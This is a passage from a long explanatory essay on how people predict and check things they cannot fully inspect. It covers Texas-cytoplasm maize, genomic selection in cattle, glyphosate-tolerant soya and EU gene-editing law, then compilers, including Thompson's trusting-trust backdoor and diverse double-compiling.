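The other great breeding failure of 1970 was much harder to foresee. A maize plant has male flowers in the tassel at the top and female flowers on the ears. To produce hybrid seed, a company grows two varieties side by side and stops one from pollinating itself. Crews used to do this by pulling off its tassels. Breeders then found a plant in Texas that produced no working pollen and passed this trait on through its cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus. Maize inherits its cytoplasm from the mother plant. With this trait, seed companies no longer had to pull tassels. They used a father variety with genes that restored fertility, so the farmer's crop still made pollen.

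The Texas cytoplasm, as breeders called it, saved so much labour that by 1970 about 85% of the hybrid maize in the United States carried it. That summer a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight spread north from the Gulf states. It did little harm to maize with ordinary cytoplasm but devastated the Texas type. Some southern farmers lost nearly everything. The country as a whole lost about 15% of its crop, worth around a billion dollars, and seed companies went back to pulling tassels.

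Researchers in the Philippines had reported as early as 1961 that maize with Texas cytoplasm was unusually vulnerable to the blight. American growers saw no such weakness, and could have tested the maize in Iowa for years without finding it, because the strain of fungus that attacked this maize was not yet common in their fields.

After the epidemic, plant scientists tried to keep the useful sterility while removing the vulnerability to the fungus. They grew maize cells in dishes, exposed them to the fungus's toxin, and raised plants from the cells that survived. The plants resisted the toxin, but they also made pollen again. The reason became clear in 1986, when Dewey, Levings and Timothy, at North Carolina State University, described a gene now called *T-urf13*. The gene is in the mitochondria, the structures that release energy in a cell and carry a few genes of their own. Its protein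 sits in the mitochondrion's inner membrane, and when the toxin binds to it, the membrane leaks and the mitochondrion stops working. Bacteria engineered to make the protein also became sensitive to the toxin. Many of the plants that had regained fertility had lost the gene. Scientists understand less well why the same protein stops pollen from forming.

This is an extreme case of pleiotropy. One gene caused both the trait that breeders wanted and the weakness that ruined the crop, which is why attempts to separate them kept failing. But knowing the gene in 1969 might not have prevented the epidemic, because the protein looks dangerous only to someone who also knows about the toxin, and the fungus that made the toxin had barely appeared. The weakness became a national disaster because almost the whole country had planted the same cytoplasm. Planting several kinds would have limited the damage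 without any knowledge of genes.

### Predicting merit from markers

By the end of the twentieth century, geneticists could read thousands of markers, places in the DNA where individuals of a species differ. Breeders could use them to look for the genes behind a valuable trait, then select animals that carried the good versions. In 2001, Theo Meuwissen, Ben Hayes and Mike Goddard proposed skipping the search for genes. Their method, genomic selection, starts with animals that have both performance records and marker readings. A statistical model assigns every stretch of the genome a small positive or negative value, so that each animal's total matches its record as well as possible. Breeders can then read a newborn calf's markers, add up the values, and predict how good its offspring will be.

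Meuwissen and his colleagues tested the idea on a simulated population, in which they knew each animal's true genetic value. When they used only the stretches of genome that seemed to have the largest effects, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.32. When they used every stretch and assumed that all had effects of about the same typical size, which was far from true, the correlation rose to 0.73. More flexible statistical methods reached 0.85. Selecting only the stretches that seemed most important made the predictions worse because many effects that look large in a limited set of records are due to chance.

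A marker is useful if it lies close enough to a gene that matters for animals to inherit the two together, even if the marker itself has no effect. The link weakens over the generations, so breeders must keep adding new records and refitting the model to keep its predictions accurate. The heritabilities in the breeder's equation also need regular updating.

Genomic selection was well suited to dairy farming. A bull gives no milk, so breeders had to wait for his daughters to grow up and produce some before they could evaluate him. In their textbook, Walsh and Lynch calculate the effect of such a wait for a trait that males do show themselves, with a heritability of 0.25. Testing 12 offspring raises the accuracy of a male's evaluation from 0.5 to 0.67. But if that adds a year before he becomes a father, raising the parents' combined ages from three years to four, yearly progress stays the same.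 With genomic selection, breeders can evaluate a calf at birth. Walsh and Lynch attribute most of the gain to this speed rather than to better accuracy.

The industry switched quickly. *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* dates the first official evaluations to January 2009, using a chip that read 54,001 markers. Within a few years, most breedings were to bulls with only a genomic evaluation and no milking daughters. Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues found in *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* (2019) that yearly genetic progress in France rose by 33% in Holstein bulls, 50% in Montbéliarde and 71% in Normande, while the time between generations fell by a factor of 1.7 to 2.

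Faster selection also brings side effects sooner. In 1998, before the method existed, Rauw and colleagues predicted that DNA techniques would speed up both production and the harm that came with it. So far, the results for recorded traits are better than they feared. *Assessment of Genetic and Health Management of Tunisian Holstein Dairy Herds*, reviewing the method's first nine years in the United States, reports that the strongest responses came in traits with low heritability, such as the pregnancy rate of a bull's daughters and the length of a cow's productive life. But those traits responded because breeders had put them in the index. A harmful change in a trait that nobody records would now build up faster too.

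### Is it worth finding the genes?

Rauw and colleagues called selection without knowledge of the underlying physiology "essentially a black box technique". They thought breeders had spent too much effort on statistics and too little on biology, and that identifying genes and their functions would let breeders anticipate side effects instead of discovering them afterwards. The best argument against their view is the success of genomic selection, which doesn't look for causes. Breeders made faster progress with it than ever before, and it even helped them improve fertility.

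Ma and colleagues looked for the causes of the fertility decline by comparing the DNA of the unselected Minnesota cows with that of modern Holsteins. They identified 234 regions that selection had changed, 125 of which contained or lay near a total of 198 genes with a known role in fertility. That alone doesn't prove much, because so many genes play some part in reproduction that a search of large regions is bound to find some. Their better evidence is that markers in the regions with fertility genes showed a stronger conflict between milk and pregnancy rate than markers across the whole genome. They hope the results will help breeders reverse the decline.

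A list of 198 genes does not explain how they affect pregnancy rate, just as a list of a scanner's parts does not explain how it makes a picture. Ma and colleagues point out that the individual effects are probably small and difficult to detect reliably. For a trait like this, a breeder may do better to record more cows than to study more genes. Even a gene with a large effect can be of little use. *DGAT1* has the strongest known influence on milk production in dairy cattle, yet its variants have hardly changed in frequency since the mid-1980s, because breeders want high yields of milk, fat and protein, and the version that raises fat yield lowers the other two.

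The argument for finding the gene is much better when a single gene causes most of the effect. Once scientists knew about *T-urf13*, they could check any maize plant for it without waiting for an epidemic, and they knew why further crossing would never separate the sterility from the weakness. Knowledge of physiology can also help, even when the genes are unknown. People already knew in 1964 that a cow needs energy both to make milk and to conceive, and a breeder who took that seriously could have started recording fertility decades before 2003.

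## Genetic modification: a known change in a partly known organism

While breeders pick a trait and accept whatever genes come with it, genetic engineers insert a gene whose product they know into a plant they understand much less well. The best-known example is soya that survives glyphosate, the weedkiller sold as Roundup. Soya engineered to resist a herbicide, insects or both grew on 83% of the world's soya land in 2015, according to *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

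### How soya came to survive a weedkiller

Plants make three amino acids (phenylalanine, tyrosine and tryptophan) that they need to build proteins. One step depends on an enzyme called EPSPS, which joins two smaller molecules. The herbicide glyphosate blocks the slot on the enzyme where one of these molecules, PEP, normally fits, so the plant runs short of the three amino acids and dies. People don't have this enzyme and get the amino acids from food. Ordinary soya has the enzyme, so spraying a growing crop would kill the soya along with the weeds.

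Scientists at Monsanto, the American company that sold glyphosate, wanted a version of the enzyme that would keep working when exposed to it. Altering a plant's own EPSPS was difficult, because changes that kept glyphosate out tended to hinder PEP too. They found a better version in a soil bacterium living in waste from a glyphosate factory, where only bacteria that tolerated the chemical would have survived.

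Monsanto's scientists could show that this enzyme resisted glyphosate, but structural biologists didn't explain how until 2006, ten years after the soya went on sale. The bacterial enzyme has the amino acid alanine where plant enzymes have glycine, which is smaller. Alanine's extra bulk leaves room for PEP but forces glyphosate to fold up, and in that shape it doesn't block the enzyme. When the biologists replaced this one alanine with glycine, the enzyme became sensitive to glyphosate.

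The DNA that Monsanto added to soya has four main parts. The first, from a plant virus, keeps the gene switched on. The second, from petunia, encodes a short tag that carries the enzyme into the chloroplasts, where plants make these amino acids. The third is the bacterial gene itself, and the fourth is a signal that marks where the gene ends. The engineers could state the role of each part, so this was design in the sense used so far.

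Getting the DNA into a plant was more like a search. The researchers coated microscopic gold particles with the DNA and fired them into soya tissue. In a few cells the DNA joined a chromosome, at a place they hadn't chosen. They grew plants from the tissue and identified the ones that had taken up the DNA using a second added gene, which makes cells turn blue in a laboratory test. They then sprayed the plants with glyphosate and kept the ones that did best. All of the first commercial glyphosate-tolerant soya descends from a single plant, and breeders spread the gene from that plant by crossing.

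### What the makers know and what they don't

Someone who knows this mechanism can predict that the soya should survive glyphosate but not a weedkiller that attacks a different enzyme, and that without the petunia tag the new enzyme would end up in the wrong part of the cell. The insertion's effects on the rest of the plant are harder to predict. The new DNA may land in the middle of a gene and disable it, or change how active a neighbouring gene is. The new protein may also take part in reactions that nobody anticipated.

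The makers did not even have a complete description of what they had inserted. In 2001, after farmers had grown the soya for five years, researchers in Belgium examined one end of the insertion. Beyond the signal that was supposed to mark the end of the gene, they found another fragment of the same gene, about 250 DNA letters long. After that came more than 500 letters that matched no sequence they knew, probably soya DNA rearranged when the gene was inserted. Nobody has shown that the extra pieces do any harm, and the safety tests had covered them, because the tested plants contained them. Tests on a whole plant can detect the effects of features its makers don't know about, as long as those effects show up in something the testers measure.

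Regulators now ask for more detail. *Regulation of Current and Future Genetically Engineered Crops*, a chapter of the National Academies study, describes guidelines that the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the international body for food standards, issued in 2003. Some of the requirements concern how the plant works. Developers must report how many insertions there are, the DNA sequence at their borders, how the plant uses the new genes, and whether the activity of its own genes has changed. The other requirements are measurements that a laboratory could make on any plant. Developers must test the new protein for toxicity and whether it could cause allergies, and compare the plant's main nutrients and other substances with those of the unmodified crop.

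### Crosses, radiation and gene editing

A conventional cross changes far more. Soya has about 46,000 genes, and each offspring of a cross gets a copy of every one from each parent. To get a single disease-resistance gene from a wild relative, a breeder crosses it with the crop, then repeatedly crosses the offspring back to the crop, each time keeping plants that resist the disease. On average, each of these backcrosses halves the number of genes with a copy from the wild parent. After six, 1 in 64 genes still has one, or about 700 genes, and the breeder usually doesn't know what most of them do. Genes next to the wanted one are especially hard to get rid of.

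Other breeders create new variation by damaging DNA. They expose thousands of seeds to radiation or a chemical, grow the survivors, and keep any plant with a useful change. Golden Promise, a barley long popular with whisky distillers, came from seed treated with gamma rays. A plant kept for one good mutation will usually carry many others at random places in its DNA, and for most of the method's history nobody had a practical way to look for them.

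Gene editing targets a chosen place in the DNA. In the most common method, CRISPR/Cas9, researchers make a short guide molecule that matches about 20 letters of the target. An enzyme follows the guide and cuts the DNA there. The cell then repairs the cut, often losing or gaining a few letters in a way that disables the gene. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the method, has compared it to a surgeon's scalpel (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, 2024). The enzyme sometimes cuts at similar sequences elsewhere, but breeders can read the edited plants' DNA and discard any plants with unwanted cuts.

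People know the change to the DNA best when they edit a gene, less well when they insert one, and far less well when they cross plants or use radiation. Their ability to predict the resulting plant doesn't follow the same order. Someone who crosses two ordinary soya varieties knows almost nothing about the genes involved, yet can be fairly confident of getting edible soya, because people have been eating both parents for years. Someone who edits a gene may know every altered letter and still not know everything the altered gene does. The gene behind the Texas maize disaster had two effects that breeders could not separate, and they would have had the same problem if they had inserted it by a precise method.

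### What the National Academies found

The National Academies gave the question to a committee of 20, which heard 80 speakers and read more than 700 documents and comments from the public. On health, it looked at several kinds of comparison between engineered and conventional crops.

Researchers compared the chemical composition of engineered plants with that of nearly identical varieties without the added gene. They found statistically significant differences, but these fell within the range seen among conventional varieties. Newer methods take thousands of measurements at once, covering which genes are active, which proteins the plant makes, and which small molecules its cells contain. In most cases, these measurements differed less between engineered plants and their counterparts than among conventional varieties grown in different places.

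The committee saw no sign of harm in feeding trials, usually on rodents, though it criticised the design of many of them. The usual protocols use few animals. If a disease affects 5% of rats on the ordinary diet and 10% on the engineered one, a researcher with 20 rats in each group would expect one sick rat in the first group and two in the second. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researcher would need more than 400 rats in each group. Farm records cover far more animals, and the committee found no decline in livestock health after farms began using engineered feed.

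For people, it compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where engineered ingredients have been common since the mid-1990s, with those in the United Kingdom and western Europe, where people eat much less of them. Cancer trends were broadly similar in both regions, and the committee found no link between engineered food and obesity, diabetes, kidney disease, autism, coeliac disease or food allergies. Overall, it found no evidence that the engineered foods on sale posed a higher health risk than conventional ones.

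The committee cautioned that any new food may have slight effects, good or bad, that testers miss or that take years to develop, and that comparisons between whole countries are open to many biases. Almost all the evidence concerned two traits, herbicide resistance and insect resistance, in soya, maize and cotton. A crop that makes a new nutrient could behave differently. The result is therefore good evidence about the particular plants studied, but weaker evidence about genetic modification as a method.

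The most obvious problem with glyphosate-tolerant crops was resistant weeds. In 1997, four Monsanto scientists argued that weeds were unlikely to evolve resistance to glyphosate, because making a resistant crop had taken complicated laboratory work that was unlikely to be duplicated in nature. By 2016 the committee had found resistant weeds in many places. Some populations of Palmer amaranth, a serious weed in American cotton and soya, had evolved resistance in a way the engineers had not used. They carried many extra copies of the gene for the ordinary enzyme, EPSPS, over a hundred in some plants, and made more of it than the herbicide could block. The scientists understood the enzyme very well, but their knowledge of it led them to the wrong conclusion about the weeds. A plant breeder who knew nothing about EPSPS but had seen weeds become resistant to other herbicides would have made a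 better forecast.

### Regulating the method or the plant

Many countries have what the National Academies call process-based regulation. A crop made by certain genetic techniques has to pass a safety review before sale, while a crop with a similar trait from conventional breeding does not. The National Academies give an example of how arbitrary this can become. One breeder could use CRISPR to change a couple of amino acids in a protein so that a plant resists a herbicide. Another could treat thousands of plants with a chemical or radiation, read their DNA, and pick out one with only the same change. The risks and benefits would appear similar, but regulators would call the first plant genetically engineered and the second conventional.

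The committee recommended regulating the plant according to its characteristics instead. Regulators would ask whether a new variety has novel features, intended or not, whether those features could be hazardous, and how many people or ecosystems would be exposed to them. The newer laboratory methods would help them find unintended changes. A variety would need no further safety tests if its chemical profile lay within the range of existing varieties, or differed only in ways that scientists understood and considered harmless. It would need further tests if the differences suggested a hazard or if nobody could interpret them. Under this scheme a regulator needs to understand the differences, but not how the breeder produced them.

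A chemical profile would probably have revealed the toxicity of the Lenape potato, but not the weakness of Texas maize. The committee also noted that an unusual profile is not in itself a sign of danger, so some harmless plants would need extra tests only because no one could explain their profiles.

European law took a different approach. The European Union's 2001 directive on genetically modified organisms exempted plants produced by older methods of mutagenesis, the deliberate production of mutations by radiation or chemicals, because these methods had a long safety record. A French farmers' union, Confédération paysanne, went to court over whether the exemption also covered newer methods. On 25 July 2018, in case C-528/16, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it did not cover methods that had appeared, or had mostly developed, since the directive. A plant with one edited DNA letter therefore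 came under the same rules as soya with a bacterial gene, while a plant with many random mutations from gamma rays remained exempt.

### The new European rules

The EU has since changed its rules for edited plants. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), adopted on 17 June 2026, creates two categories. Category 1 plants, which could also have occurred naturally or come from conventional breeding, are exempt from the rules for genetically modified organisms once the authorities have verified that they qualify. Other plants made with these techniques fall into category 2 and still need a risk assessment and authorisation. Plants with genes from species they could not cross with, such as the soya, stay under the older law. So do edited animals and microorganisms, because legislators thought too little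 was known about them.

The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. Until then, edited plants remain under the existing rules. The Commission has not yet decided what information developers must supply, and asked the public for evidence on this between 31 August and 28 September 2026. England already has a similar system for what it calls precision-bred plants, according to Defra's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026), and English law also provides a framework for animals.

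The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* is only partly right to describe the change as a move from regulating the process to regulating the final plant. To decide whether a plant belongs in category 1, officials look at the size, type and number of changes to its DNA. The Commission's 2023 proposal allowed up to 20 modifications in any plant, which led Inf'OGM, a French group critical of the reform, to describe such a plant as "different, but equivalent". The final version sets a limit in proportion to the number of copies of its genome the plant has. Counting changes to DNA does not measure what is in the plant. An unusual composition matters mainly under a separate law on novel foods, which applies if the nutritional value or the level of undesirable substances has changed significantly.

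The rules also still depend on the breeding method. Edited plants designed to tolerate herbicides cannot enter category 1, because they may encourage resistant weeds or heavier spraying. The legislators acknowledged that this can happen with any breeding technique, yet the exclusion applies only to plants made by the new techniques. Organic farmers cannot use even category 1 plants, although they can use conventional varieties that carry the same kinds of mutation. Sellers must also label category 1 seed.

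Developers who apply for category 1 status must provide scientific evidence connecting the genetic changes to the intended trait. A breeder who found a good plant after irradiating seeds never had to explain why it was good. The new requirement excludes edited plants from category 1 if nobody can explain why they work, but it doesn't require developers to show that the change has no other effects.

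Opponents have already gone to court. *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*, from GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified food, reports two cases that appeared on the EU's judicial portal on 23 September 2026. Slovakia is suing the Parliament and the Council in the Court of Justice (C-1034/26), and the German organic breeders Dottenfelder Bio-Saat and others have brought a case in the lower General Court (T-622/26).

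### Is a precise change a predictable one?

Gerd Winter, a specialist in European law in Bremen, wrote the complaint for eight companies and four farming associations that are challenging the rules. According to taz's *Genetisch veränderte Pflanzen*, he argues that a limit based on the number of altered DNA letters is misleading, because small changes can have larger effects on how a plant functions. He is right about the biology, since a single amino acid in the bacterial enzyme determines whether a plant survives spraying.

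But small mutations can have large effects however they arise. The plant molecular biologist Detlef Weigel, quoted in Último Segundo's *O que são alimentos editados geneticamente?* (2026), sees no convincing scientific reason to treat an edited plant like a classic transgenic one if it has no foreign DNA and only changes that could arise naturally. Martin Pýcha, who heads a Czech farming union, goes further in iDNES.cz's *Jednodušší genetické úpravy rostlin dostaly v EU zelenou*. He calls it a paradox that the EU forbade precise methods, where breeders know which genes they affect and how, while it allowed radiation and mutagenic chemicals, whose effects they don't know. His comparison is fair, although the EU did not strictly forbid the new methods, since a developer could apply for authorisation.

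Critics can answer that a gene editor can make combinations that chance would almost never produce. Bread wheat has three sets of chromosomes and usually three versions of each gene. If a chemical treatment disables a given version in 1 in 1,000 plants, it will disable all three in about 1 in a billion. A gene editor can target all three at once. However, a conventional breeder could find three plants, each with a different version disabled, and combine the changes by crossing. This would take longer but produce much the same wheat. The phrase "could have come from conventional breeding" therefore covers plants that are possible in principle but that nobody was likely to find in a field.

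The critics' other argument is that long use is evidence of safety. Older methods have produced thousands of varieties, and people have eaten them for decades with few known problems. This is a form of black-box testing, and it can be informative. Suppose breeders released 3,000 varieties by one method and none of them hurt anybody. If 1 in 1,000 such varieties were harmful, the chance of a record this clean would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. The calculation assumes that somebody would have noticed any harm, which is reasonable for a potato that makes people sick the same day but much less so for a small rise in a common disease.

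It also assumes that the next variety resembles the earlier ones. That holds reasonably well for another round of the same mutagenesis on the same crop. It is less certain for a new method, which is the best reason for having treated gene editing with some caution when it was new. But a method's record grows with each year of use, and people have now eaten glyphosate-tolerant soya for three decades. Anyone who accepts long use as evidence for irradiated barley has to accept it as some evidence for the soya too, even though the soya was made by the process that the rules single out.

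Defenders of editing face a similar problem when they criticize older methods because breeders don't know what they have changed. That could equally be a reason to test the products of those methods more, which few of these defenders want. The National Academies' proposal is more consistent because it would apply the same questions to a plant from a cross, a gamma-ray source or a gene editor. A breeder who knows exactly which gene has changed would still have an advantage under this proposal, because it would be easier to choose which substances to measure and to explain an odd result.

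## Compilers: programs that write programs

A compiler has to translate a program's statements into processor instructions without changing the result. People designed both the programming language and the processor, and wrote down what each statement and each instruction does. A genetic engineer, by contrast, adds a known gene to a plant that nobody designed.

A processor carries out only simple instructions, such as adding two numbers or copying one into memory. A single line of source code may stand for dozens of them. The compiler works out the structure of the source code and rewrites the code in an intermediate form that nobody has to read. It then improves this version, for instance by removing calculations whose results the program never uses, and chooses instructions for the processor.

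Almost nobody reads the machine instructions a compiler produces, because there are too many of them and programmers rarely need to. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) describes a small job in which 47 lines of source code became about 1,000 instructions. The program's first results were wrong. By studying them, the programmer found his mistake in one line of the source code, without having to trace what the 1,000 instructions were doing. He corrected the line and compiled the program again.

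### Dividing by ten

Someone who does read a compiler's output may find it baffling. Suppose a program divides a 32-bit unsigned integer (a whole number from 0 to 4,294,967,295) by 10 and drops the remainder, so that 57 gives 5. The compiled program often multiplies the integer by 3,435,973,837 and shifts the product 35 binary places to the right instead of dividing. Compilers do this because processors multiply faster than they divide.

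Shifting a number 35 places to the right divides it by 2³⁵, which is 34,359,738,368, and drops the remainder. For 57, the calculation is:

57 × 3,435,973,837 = 195,850,508,709

195,850,508,709 / 2³⁵ ≈ 5.7000000003, which becomes 5

The strange constant is 2³⁵/10 rounded up to a whole number, or exactly (2³⁵ + 2)/10. Multiplying by it and dividing by 2³⁵ therefore gives:

*n* × (2³⁵ + 2) / (10 × 2³⁵) = *n*/10 + *n*/(5 × 2³⁵)

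The last term is the error from rounding up. It is less than 1/40 because *n* is less than 2³². The fractional part of *n*/10 is at most 0.9, so an error smaller than 1/10 cannot push the result up to the next whole number. The answer is therefore exact for every 32-bit unsigned integer.

A shift of 34 places, with 2³⁴/10 rounded up to 1,717,986,919, fails even though it looks just as plausible, because the error can reach about 0.15, which is too much. The first wrong answer comes at 2,863,311,539, where the result is one too high, so testing every number up to two billion would reveal nothing wrong.

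A computer could check all 4.3 billion inputs to the 32-bit version fairly quickly. Checking every 64-bit integer at a billion a second would take about 585 years, but the same proof works with a larger constant and a longer shift. Although the output is opaque to a reader who doesn't know the trick, a compiler writer can state the rule in a few lines, prove it, and let the compiler apply it to other divisors.

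### FORTRAN and its doubters

In the early 1950s, most programmers wrote the processor's instructions themselves and doubted that a machine could do it well. *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (Backus, 1981) describes this skepticism in 1954, when John Backus led a small team designing a compiler for IBM's new 704 computer. Earlier systems for "automatic programming" had slowed computers down by a factor of five or ten, and customers who heard the team's plans mostly didn't believe them. The team feared that people would reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as handwritten ones.

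The handwritten programs weren't especially clear, though. In *Transcript of Presentation*, the printed version of a talk about the project, Backus said that programming was "really a black art" and that each programmer had inscrutable tricks for making programs fast. Some of the details the compiler hid had previously been clear only to the programmer who wrote them.

The team divided the compiler into six sections, each planned by one to three people. The 704 had only three index registers, which programs used to step through tables of numbers, and it was hard to decide what each should hold at any moment. Backus suggested that the early sections write a program for an imaginary 704 with unlimited index registers. A later section simulated this program to estimate how often each part would run, and the next rewrote it for three registers. The program for the imaginary machine was another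 intermediate design. No computer could run it, but it let the people planning the early sections leave the problem of assigning registers to someone else.

The compiler's output often astonished the team when they first saw it in 1956. Sometimes the compiler had rearranged a calculation so radically that they thought it had made a mistake, until they studied the code and found it correct. In his talk, Backus said that many of the changes surprised even the people who had written the section responsible, but they could explain the changes afterwards. Robert Nelson or Irving Ziller could work out how the code stepped through a table, and Peter Sheridan could say how a formula had become unrecognisable. They had written the rules that the compiler followed, so they could trace an odd result back to a rule. Hillis could not explain his evolved sorting programs this way.

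Backus was recalling this two decades later, and he admits he had misremembered for years where the team got the idea of using algebraic notation. But Ryckman, a customer who supervised computer operations at General Motors, had a similar memory of the output. In *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks*, he said it was "great sport" in the early days of FORTRAN there to look through the compiled code and either marvel at the compiler or question its sanity.

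Most users judged FORTRAN by how much work it saved and how fast its programs ran. The programmer with the 47 lines wrote them in four hours. He thought writing the instructions by hand might have taken three days and would not have made the program appreciably faster. His estimate is weak evidence, since Backus and colleagues chose the example and warned that one such case is seldom a good measure. According to Ryckman's figures, which cover more work, programming effort at General Motors fell to between a fifth and a tenth of its earlier level, and the total cost, including computer time, fell by a factor of 2.5. By autumn 1958, FORTRAN was producing more than half the instructions that ran on about 66 IBM 704s.

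Other programmers could still understand the compiler itself after one of its experts left. Sheldon Best, who designed the intricate section that assigned the three index registers, returned to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before the team had finished debugging. Richard Goldberg and David Sayre took over his section, drew careful diagrams of it, and fixed the remaining errors. IBM also sent every customer a complete listing of the compiler, in a volume four or five inches thick.

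### Short programs found by search

A program can find optimisations by simple search, without starting from a rule that somebody thought of. In 1987, Alexia Massalin described a "superoptimizer", which looks for the shortest sequence of instructions that computes a given function. It tries every possible sequence up to a certain length and keeps those that give the desired answers (Cox, 2008, *Superoptimizer*).

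One of Massalin's examples is a function that gives 1 for a positive number, 0 for zero and −1 for a negative number. *Superoptimizers*, Patel's slides about Massalin's paper, shows the usual solution, which compares the number with zero and jumps to different instructions depending on the result. The superoptimizer found a three-instruction solution for an Intel processor, with no comparisons or jumps. The first instruction sets a register, a small storage place in the processor, to −1 if the number is negative and to 0 otherwise. The second reverses the number's sign and, as a side effect, sets a one-bit marker called the carry to 1 unless the number was zero. The third doubles the register and adds the carry.

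| Number | Register after first instruction | Carry after second | Register after third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0 | 1 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Negative | −1 | 1 | −1 − 1 + 1 = −1 |

Few programmers would think of this, but anyone who knows the three instructions can check it. Cox notes that the superoptimizer's own tests don't guarantee an exact match, and that a person can determine whether the match is exact by analysing the code. The search provided no explanation, but the program was short enough for people to supply one. Hillis's programs also consisted of exactly defined instructions, but apparently there were too many of them, interacting in too many ways, for people to explain.

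Length also limits this kind of search. If there are 100 possible instructions at each step, there are a million sequences of three and 10²⁰ sequences of ten. Compiler writers have therefore used superoptimizers mainly to find short tricks that ordinary compilers miss. They can then prove that a trick is correct and add it to the compiler as a rule.

### From descriptions to circuits

Chip designers use similar tools. An engineer uses a hardware description language, such as Verilog, to specify what a circuit should do rather than drawing the circuit. For example, the engineer might specify that an output equals *a* when a control signal is on and *b* when it is off. A synthesis tool turns this description into logic gates, which are small circuits that combine ones and zeros. Other tools place the gates on the chip and route the wires between them. A large chip has billions of transistors,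 too many for anyone to place by hand or review one at a time.

Placement is largely a search. The tool may move gates around and keep arrangements with shorter wires. Engineers often cannot say why a particular gate ended up where it did. But moving a gate does not change which gates it connects to, so every arrangement the tool considers is meant to compute the same thing. The search affects the chip's size, speed and power use, and engineers check separately that signals will still arrive on time.

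Engineers also use programs called equivalence checkers to prove that the gates match the written description. The circuit with *a*, *b* and a control signal has only 2³ = 8 combinations of inputs, so a checker could try them all. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸, which is too many to try, so the checker has to compare the structure of the circuit with the description. It often does this by matching small pieces and using those matches to prove that larger pieces match. If the check passes, engineers can reason about the description instead of the gates, but the description may still describe the wrong circuit.

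### Behaviour that is missing from the source code

All this assumes that the compiler follows its own source code. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, explained why it might not in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). His argument depends on the fact that programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so they need an existing compiler to translate the new one.

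He began with a harmless example. C programmers use codes for unprintable characters, such as \n for a new line. Suppose they want to add \v for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. They first write the number 11 into the compiler's source code and compile it. The resulting compiler can translate \v, so they can now replace the 11 in the source code with \v. From then on, the source code defines \v as \v and no longer contains the number 11, but each compiler builds the number into the next one.

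A malicious programmer could pass on a backdoor in the same way. Thompson altered a C compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that he knew. He also made it add both alterations whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete them from the source code. Anyone who read the source of both programs would find nothing wrong, and recompiling them with the altered compiler would not remove the backdoor. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny will protect you from using untrusted ..."

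Paul Karger and Roger Schell had already described the danger in a 1974 security review for the US Air Force. Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) reports that Thompson's version worked against another group at Bell Labs, who never noticed it, but that it never left the company. Thompson himself understood what his compiler did. Everyone else had a full, readable but incorrect explanation of it, which in some ways is worse than having none.

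### Checking one compiler with another

Wheeler credits the best-known reply to Henry Spencer, who posted the idea in 1998. Suppose we suspect a compiler, A, that is said to have been built by compiling its own source code with an identical copy of itself. We compile A's source code with a second compiler, T, written by other people. The result, B, will probably contain different instructions from A, because T translates programs in its own way, but both should behave as A's source code specifies. Compiling A's source code again, this time with B, should therefore produce an exact copy of A. If A contains something extra that T did not put into B, the new file will differ from A.

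T may be slow and may contain hidden behaviour, as long as this doesn't affect the result. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways. The comparison is easy, since a computer only has to check whether two files are identical. Someone comparing A's instructions with its source code by hand would have to understand both.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, used theorem-proving software to help prove that, under stated assumptions, a match shows that a compiler's executable corresponds to its source code. He also tried the method on real compilers. One test used two small Lisp compilers by Wolfgang Goerigk, one of which Goerigk had deliberately corrupted. Both translated an ordinary mathematical program correctly but treated a login program differently. Double-compiling exposed the corrupted compiler,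 and the differences between the files immediately pointed to the login program.

Wheeler's test of tcc, a small C compiler, at first failed even though he had good reason to think that nobody had tampered with it. After much effort he traced the mismatch to two accidental faults. The compiler mishandled certain small negative numbers, so when it compiled itself, the copy produced longer instructions than necessary. It also stored some 10-byte numbers in 12-byte spaces and left whatever happened to be in the other two bytes. After he worked around both faults, the files matched. The method also worked on GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, with Intel's compiler as T, though Wheeler had to use an old version of GCC because Intel's compiler could not easily handle newer ones.

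A match shows only that A corresponds to its source code. If the source code contains a back door or a mistake, A will contain it too, so someone still has to read the source. The method also requires a reason to trust that T doesn't share the problem.

Another reply is to rebuild everything from a program small enough for a person to inspect. A programmer checks this program by hand and uses it to build a slightly more capable one from readable source code. That program builds the next, and the chain continues up to a modern compiler. In 2023, the GNU Guix project, which develops a system for installing software, announced a chain that starts from a program of 357 bytes. Unlike double-compiling, this method doesn't require a second compiler that is free of the trick. People still have to trust the processor and the operating system that runs the build, and Thompson had warned that somebody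 could hide the same trick in hardware, but they have to take much less on trust overall.

### Random programs and a proved compiler

Compilers go wrong by accident far more often than by sabotage. To look for such mistakes, a team at the University of Utah built Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. Researchers had tested compilers with random programs for decades, but C makes this difficult. The C standard leaves the meaning of many programs undefined, such as those that divide by zero, and a compiler may do anything with them. The team designed Csmith to avoid these cases while still using a large part of the language.

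The team compiled the same random program with several compilers and ran the results. Each compiled version ended by printing a number that summarised the values it had calculated. Nobody knew in advance what the number should be, but if one version printed a different number from the others, its compiler had probably translated the program incorrectly. This form of black-box testing is called differential testing, a term that jifengwu2k (2022), in *Paper Reading*, traces to William McKeeman in 1998.

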